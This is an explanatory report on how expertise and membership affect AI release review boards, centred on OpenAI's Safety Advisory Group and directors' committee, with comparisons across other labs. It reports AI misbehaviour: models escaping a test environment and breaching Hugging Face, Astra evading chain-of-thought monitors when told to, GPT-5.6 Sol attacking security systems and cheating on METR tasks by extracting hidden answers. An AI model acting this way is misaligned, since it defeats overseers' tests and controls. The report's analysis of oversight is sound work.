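# How expertise and composition affect AI release review boards

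## What does a release review board do, and what counts as doing it well?

A release review board approves artificial intelligence models for internal or public use, or advises the person who does. Companies developing the most advanced models set up these boards because a new model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The members read test results, question the staff who produced them and judge whether the remaining danger is small enough. Their conclusion informs the safety sign-off, the recorded decision that a model's remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use.

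A release decision depends as much on the model's stated use as on the model itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" to mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and treats it as a matter of degree. A company can restrict a model to its own employees, sell access through an interface it controls, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once the weights are public, the company cannot withdraw them. A board could sensibly accept one of these arrangements and refuse another for the same model.

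### One release, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed public account of such a review. It describes how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's staff board, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of leaders from several parts of the company. The procedure is changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

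OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model opens a new route, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, and needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

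Suppose OpenAI has trained a new flagship model and wants to sell access to it. Staff first run automated tests with warning levels set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may find better techniques later. Staff put the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. After reviewing the report, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by human experts.

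If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, present evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. For harm caused by a malicious user, they might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. For harm the model causes on its own initiative, they need different arguments, such as that the model lacks the necessary access or that overseers would detect and stop it.

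The board then tests those arguments. A member might ask whether the testers tried as hard to defeat the refusals as a real attacker would, how long a human reviewer takes to act on an alert, or whether a competitor's model already offers the same help. On the safeguards, the framework leaves the SAG three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends deployment.
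- It asks for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different conditions of deployment or stronger safeguards.

Even when the group makes a finding of insufficiency, it therefore explains what would change the answer. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as the risk allows. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who accepts or declines the residual risk and makes the final decision. A committee of directors can review that decision, and the company's board of directors can reverse it.

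OpenAI's decisions in 2026 illustrate all of these outcomes, although a company's decision may differ from its advisers' recommendation. OpenAI first thought that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after concluding that the model did not meet its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

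Review now also starts earlier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get it. The post says only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which is looser than the 2025 rule that the group reviews every covered deployment. Because the post is a summary, the looser wording may not reflect a difference in practice.

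### Residual risk and the safety case

No safeguard removes all risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to weighing the scale and probability of harm and to leaving a safety margin. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Neither document gives a probability of harm above which the company would refuse to deploy, so that limit, whether stated or unspoken, is left to judgement.

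A safety case exposes that judgement to scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI has begun to require documents of this kind for training, but in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* it calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

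*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives examples of the claims involved. It reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will assess whether training rewarded OpenAI's models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A good reviewer would notice that these claims depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts during internal use proves much less, because monitors could have missed them.

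### Advising, deciding and overseeing

OpenAI divides safety review among staff who advise, an executive who decides and directors who oversee. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no veto, and OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation. The executive also controls the money and people available for safeguards, so a recommendation to strengthen them depends on the executive both to accept it and to provide the resources.

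Directors work less directly with the evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but its members need time and help to use what they receive. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the company's sharpest critics was cautiously optimistic about the committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, particularly if it could hire staff.

The framework gives directors the power to reverse a release, but press accounts sometimes describe a power to approve one. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, for example, describes the committee as able to say yes or no to a release. A release that needs approval cannot go ahead until directors act, whereas one they can only reverse goes ahead unless they notice a problem and act in time.

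The split between advice, decision and oversight has parallels elsewhere. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies and found that all three developers set conditions for halting deployment and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

### False approvals and false holds

A board can err by approving a release whose risk is in fact unacceptable (a false approval) or by delaying or refusing one whose risk is in fact acceptable (a false hold). Both terms refer to the risk at the time of the decision, not to the outcome, because whether a release does damage depends partly on luck.

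A board should be rated by both the dangerous releases it approves and the acceptable ones it blocks. False approvals are the errors that could kill people, but a board that refused everything would make none. In an invented example, 5 of 100 proposed releases carry unacceptable risk. One board holds 40 releases and another holds 10, and both include all 5 dangerous ones. Neither board has made a false approval, but the first has blocked 35 acceptable releases and the second only 5, so the second is better at telling dangerous releases from acceptable ones.

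A board may also have a clean record because its cases were easy. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were incapable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a board could have approved all of those models without reviewing them and made no false approvals in those areas.

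False holds also do harm. OpenAI told CNA that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Withholding the model from every defender would have left such flaws open for longer. The same ability would help an attacker, which is the argument for releasing the model only to vetted customers.

A board should be more cautious the worse a false approval is relative to a false hold. Let *p* be the probability that a release carries unacceptable risk, *A* the loss from a false approval and *H* the loss from a false hold. Approving has an expected loss of *pA* and holding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*, so approval is better only when *p* is below *H*/(*A* + *H*). If a false approval would be 99 times as bad as a false hold, the board should hold any release with more than a 1 per cent chance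 of being unacceptable. Most of its holds may then turn out to be false even though it was right to make them. A board is at fault when it holds more acceptable releases than the evidence required, or fails to seek evidence that would have shown whether a release was acceptable.

### Signs of good review

Nobody can observe the true risk of a release, so an assessor of a board's work has to rely on indirect signs, each of which can mislead. The most immediate sign is the number and seriousness of the flaws the board finds in the tests, the safeguards or the argument that connects them. But if a board finds ten flaws, an assessor can't tell from the count alone whether it found most of those present or only a small fraction.

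An assessor can also compare a board's risk estimates with what people later learn. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This wrong risk estimate directly affected safeguards. But the mistake could have arisen in the tests, in their interpretation or in the review, and only an error in the review counts against a board.

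Agreement between panels is another sign of good review. If two panels read the same file and reach opposite findings, the outcome depends on who was on the panel. But agreement is weaker evidence of good review than disagreement is of bad review, because reviewers with the same training, information and incentives tend to make the same mistakes.

The conditions a board attaches to a release reveal some of its reasoning. Restricting a hacking tool to vetted security researchers, for example, addresses a specific danger. A general request for continued vigilance could apply to any model, which suggests that the board found no specific danger.

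Later events carry the most weight with the public, but they need careful interpretation. After the July breach, OpenAI replayed the incident against its improved monitoring. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the new system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the intrusion into Hugging Face. This suggests that a workable safeguard was missing, though the engineers already knew what to look for when they built the new system. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", though that figure is the state's own claim in the lawsuit. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so it is evidence about the company's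 whole system of control more than about any decision to release a product. Years without severe harm are also weak evidence of good review, since such harm would be rare even if review were mediocre.

### What a member can bring

A member can improve these judgements in four ways. One is hands-on experience, which means having recently done the kind of work under review, such as running evaluations or building safeguards. This may help a reviewer see where a test result is fragile. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SAG and the directors' committee that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else. They spoke from experience and did not present this as a measured result. They were also an interested party, since OpenAI had just dismissed all three from its safety staff.

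Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which the harm could occur. A virologist may know which step most novices fail at when trying to make a pathogen, and therefore whether a model's help with that step matters. OpenAI allows the SAG to consult domain experts even if they aren't experts in AI.

Another skill is governing risk, which requires knowing how organisations record dissent, escalate warnings and talk themselves into exceptions. A former general counsel such as Nicole Seligman, whom Fortune (2024) listed as a member of OpenAI's directors' committee, is more likely to have this skill than to have experience running evaluations.

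Independence means having no personal stake in the decision, whether through pay, career or loyalty. An executive who approves releases is poorly placed to oversee his own approvals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been due to lead the company's Safety and Security Committee, and Fortune linked his removal to concerns about conflicts of interest.

One person may not have all of these qualities. The engineer who built a safeguard knows it best but also has the strongest motive to believe it works, while an outside biologist may be independent but unable to tell a sound evaluation from a weak one.

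There is little direct evidence on which mix of members works best, because no published study relates an AI release board's decisions to its composition. Outsiders also lack the basic data for such a study. When the 2025 framework appeared, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that it did not identify the SAG's members. This report therefore relies largely on evidence from grant review, code review, inspection, medicine, banking, spaceflight and nuclear power. How well a finding applies to release boards depends on the task studied. A code reviewer looks for defects that somebody can later confirm, whereas a release board must often estimate the chance of a harm that has never occurred.

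## Who sits on the boards at AI laboratories, and how are they chosen?

Company leaders choose most of the people who review their models, and they publish little about what reviewers must know or when they must step aside. OpenAI has disclosed the most. It has published appointment rules for its staff board and named directors who oversee the board's work.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under the second version, dated April 2025, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them to preserve knowledge and experience. Leadership expects the role of chair to rotate.

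At OpenAI, the chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG." The company publishes no voting procedure, so a chair could apparently send up a recommendation that most members oppose. The executive who receives the SAG's advice also appoints the chair.

OpenAI describes the mix of members it wants only as "a diversity of perspectives". It publishes no minimum number of members and no requirement that any of them have hands-on experience or domain expertise. It also publishes no recusal rule, which would require a member with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a decision, so the published rules don't prevent an executive whose team depends on a launch from helping to assess it. OpenAI may have internal rules on these points, but outsiders can't check them.

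The group's knowledge matters well before a release decision because the group approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Staff design their tests around these threat models, so if no member of the group knows enough biology to notice a missing route to a weapon, the tests may never cover that route. The group also decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear.

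OpenAI lets leadership decide without the group so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Having a single decision-maker also makes it harder for an executive to blame a committee. But urgency alone is a weak reason to bypass the group, because the framework already includes a fast track for rapidly developing risks.

OpenAI staff have some means of noticing when leadership overrides the group. The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

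The SAG can consult outside experts, and OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners to work with its teams (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). Because the council was to be advisory, it could bring more security knowledge into the company without changing who sat on the SAG.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may change these rules. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, still refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who governs deployment.

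In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. It placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, apparently without publishing a replacement first. How the staff who supply the evidence are organised is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

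### The directors' committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The company had just disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI's existential dangers, and both of the team's leaders had resigned (Quartz, *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*).

The first committee mixed directors with the heads of technical teams. OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI Board Forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024), named four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. It also named five employees:

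- Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness
- Lilian Weng, head of safety systems
- John Schulman, head of alignment science
- Matt Knight, head of security
- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist

Five of the nine members therefore led work that the committee would examine. They could use their own knowledge to question test results and claims about safeguards, but they would also have been judging their own teams, alongside the chief executive who made the release decisions.

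In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI turned the group into an oversight committee of non-executive directors. The company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the members as Zico Kolter, who became chair, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and all five technical heads were no longer members.

The change made the committee more independent but removed the people who ran OpenAI's evaluations and built its safeguards. Some technical knowledge remained. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a study of automated ways to defeat a model's refusals. Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, brought expertise in computer security. D'Angelo is the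 chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI does not describe any of the four as a biologist, although biological weapons were among the main dangers it tested for.

To try to fill the gap, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams. This gives directors access to people with hands-on experience, but those people are often explaining their own work, so directors still need enough knowledge to notice what a briefing leaves out.

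The committee's power to stop a release is unclear. The September 2024 announcement gave it and the full board authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In February, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the committee could delay a release. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework allowed the committee to review decisions and the board to reverse them, but did not mention delaying a release.

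Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, says the committee "supposedly" has effective approval rights over the company's actions, including the power to halt releases. The campaign seems to doubt that the committee uses that power.

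### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. After leaving OpenAI he founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

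Christiano more recently worked in government, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor. He worked there on evaluating advanced models, including abilities that bear on national security, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He therefore restored some of the experience that the committee lost in 2024, without being an OpenAI employee. But he had left the company about five years earlier, and its systems for training and monitoring models had changed a great deal since, so his knowledge of evaluation is probably more current than his knowledge of how OpenAI operates.

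The government also lost some expertise through the appointment. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company developed the model. CAISI can therefore no longer use him for one of the tasks he knows best. The Foundation announced no matching rule for his work on OpenAI's committee. It did not say, for example, what he would do if the directors had to weigh a CAISI evaluation.

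Christiano joined as an open critic of the industry. In a statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he said that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

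He has said this publicly, which may make it easier for him to oppose a release. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the board of the company that builds and sells the models. Nobody has published the committee's votes, so outsiders can't yet tell how he affects its decisions.

### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra?

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the hardest known test of these arrangements, because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The 2025 framework assigns that judgement to the SAG, but neither the announcement nor the summary published at launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the SAG or the directors' committee.

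Two safety executives, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, explained the safeguards to reporters, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, but that doesn't mean they made the decision. If OpenAI kept its 2024 promise, its leaders briefed the directors' committee on the evaluations, but these accounts don't show whether they did or what the committee replied.

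US officials also reviewed Astra before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that OpenAI took part voluntarily, under a process that can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the rules, so outsiders can learn little about who examined the model or whether an objection would have mattered.

The missing names matter because the evidence on Astra took expertise to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

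Someone who had built monitors would ask how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour and how much from missed offences. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra behaved better, including a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. That result depends less on reading the model's reasoning, because testers can observe an attempted attack directly. A board could reasonably have accepted the combined evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether any of its members had the experience to ask about missed offences.

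### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, but decided against it in late September. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the company sets "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users.

None of the published accounts identifies who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company, and so does OpenAI's November post on managing risk. RedState, a partisan outlet, wrote that OpenAI's own safety team would not clear the model, but did not name anyone with the power to refuse.

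Safety staff may have withdrawn the model before it reached the SAG, the SAG may have advised against release, Altman may have decided on his own, or the directors may have stepped in. If staff withdrew the model early, the episode is evidence of good testing but not much evidence about the SAG. If the SAG persuaded a reluctant Altman to wait, that would be strong evidence that an advisory board without a veto can still affect a release.

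### The other developers

Anthropic relies on named officers more than on a committee. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, decide together whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether to deploy it. They collect comments from internal and external experts. Before deployment, they share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, with deep technical knowledge and a large stake in the company.

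The trust influences releases only indirectly, through its power to elect a share of Anthropic's directors that grows to a majority over time. Its members have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to join the US government's AI institute. Anthropic, the government and OpenAI have all turned to him for oversight, which suggests that few people combine his technical experience with enough independence for such roles.

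Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) required an appropriate corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a danger threshold could become generally available. The framework listed an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that would review the company's plans. According to the company's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, and executives responsible for operations and for responsibility work have chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company publishes the leaders' names but no full list of members.

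Microsoft, Meta and Amazon leave the release decision to senior managers. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the risk assessment goes to the executive officers who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes a review by people from several disciplines, such as engineering, law and policy, after which company leaders approve the release, ask for more information or require further safeguards. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), evaluators report a dangerous result to the senior vice-president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership must then approve the safeguards before deployment.

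xAI's published arrangements are the least developed. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company said it intended to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, but it did not describe a board that reviews releases.

The table lists the rules in these documents. "Not disclosed" means the document contains no such rule, although the company may have one internally. Some of the rules may be out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Google DeepMind has updated its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, as Future of Life Institute notes.

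| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who appoints | Expertise required | Term | Recusal | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Company leadership appoints members and chair | Not disclosed | One year, renewable | Not disclosed | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Internal and external experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not disclosed for the officer; trustees elect their successors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the officer; one year for trustees | Not disclosed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
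| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | An "appropriate" governance body | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The governance body that reviews the safety case |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Executive officers or delegates |
| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | Company leaders | Not disclosed | Disciplines suggested, but no qualifications | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company leaders |
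| Amazon | Evaluators, who report dangerous results | Senior leadership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Senior leadership |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These companies mostly identify decision-makers by their position. A chief security officer probably knows security, but a job title does not show whether someone has recently run an evaluation or built a safeguard. None of the documents specifies when a person with a stake in a launch must withdraw from the decision.

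### The disputed test in India

A board's expertise makes no difference if the company doesn't give it the model to review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board, which was meant to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without first getting the board's approval. He was repeating what others had told him.

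Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said the tests received approval afterwards. Both sides therefore agree that testing on users began before review, though Microsoft's description of small trials makes the breach sound less serious than Kokotajlo's did.

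OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by chance. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reported that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the records, she found approval for only one. Toner, a policy researcher, could discover the discrepancy without experience of training models because she asked for the documents and had the standing to receive them.

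### What the law requires

Recent rules have begun to require oversight but give little detail about who should provide it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The article mentions no qualifications for the committee's members. The accord is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI has cited that commitment in explaining its plans for embedded evaluators.

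The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about roles. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight role. Signatories also agree to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information.

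The code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing, and it gives examples of suitable research or work experience. It sets no similar standard for the directors who judge the teams' results. According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. The framework does not specify what the board's members must know about AI.

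California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe the internal governance that puts them into practice. It doesn't prescribe a board's size, mix or expertise. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar disclosure-based approach. A company could therefore comply with these provisions with a board that has no hands-on experience, provided it described its governance accurately and met its other duties.

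### How well the frameworks provide for challenge

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 AI companies with practices from other safety-critical industries, using 65 criteria on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The governance criteria include whether a committee advises management on risky decisions and whether designated people can challenge those decisions.

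Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so many companies could improve by copying one another. These totals cover all 65 criteria and shouldn't be read as grades for boards. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. A perfect mark for having an advisory committee would not show whether its members could recognise a weak evaluation.

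## Do reviewers judge better when they have done the work themselves?

Members of a release review board mostly read what other people have written about tests that other people ran. A member who has run such tests knows how they go wrong, and has probably seen a model score zero because a software tool crashed, or score well because it could open the file that held the answers. That member may recognise a result that is out of line with those of similar models, and may notice when a summary gives a score but not how many attempts the model had. Two episodes from 2026 show how much can depend on this knowledge.

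### Three figures for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50 per cent time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure does not show how long the model can keep running.

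GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the test. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

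The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of handling cheating attempts have a flaw. Counting an attempt as a failure denies the model credit for a task it might have solved honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so the top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

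A board member who saw only the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, might have been reassured. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released months earlier, and below Claude Mythos. The member needed to ask how the evaluators had scored the runs in which the model cheated, and how much a different scoring rule would change the estimate. Anyone who has read many transcripts of such runs would probably think to ask. METR made the question unnecessary by publishing all three figures and warning that none was robust, but a company's internal summary may include only one.

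A good reviewer would then have turned to METR's other evidence. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. They therefore depended more on whether those scores were sound than on the time horizon.

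METR also gave a reason to be wary of a fall in detected misbehaviour, such as the one OpenAI's monitors later recorded for Astra. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported open cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of cheating and concealment.

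### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

Companies widely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, when they released new models. Each problem comes from a real issue in a public software project. The model reads the existing code and a description of the issue, then writes a change. It succeeds only if the changed code passes tests that the model cannot see.

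By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. A board could have taken this as a sign that models were nearing a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

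The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could fix the fault and still fail because it had chosen a different name. In another, the tests covered three faults although the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies to problems that were hard for a model, and the rate in the rest of the benchmark may be much lower. That is still about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent, however capable it was.

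Some models were passing problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter in training from the software's published release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of problems or their solutions, which is evidence that they too had been trained on some of the material.

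Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less able than it is, and remembered answers make it look more able. To catch both faults, a reviewer would have had to ask to see some failed attempts beside the tests that rejected them, and to ask whether the model could have solved its hardest problems without having seen the answers. When the ability is dangerous, the faulty tests are the greater worry, because they make the model look safer than it is and so make a wrongful approval more likely.

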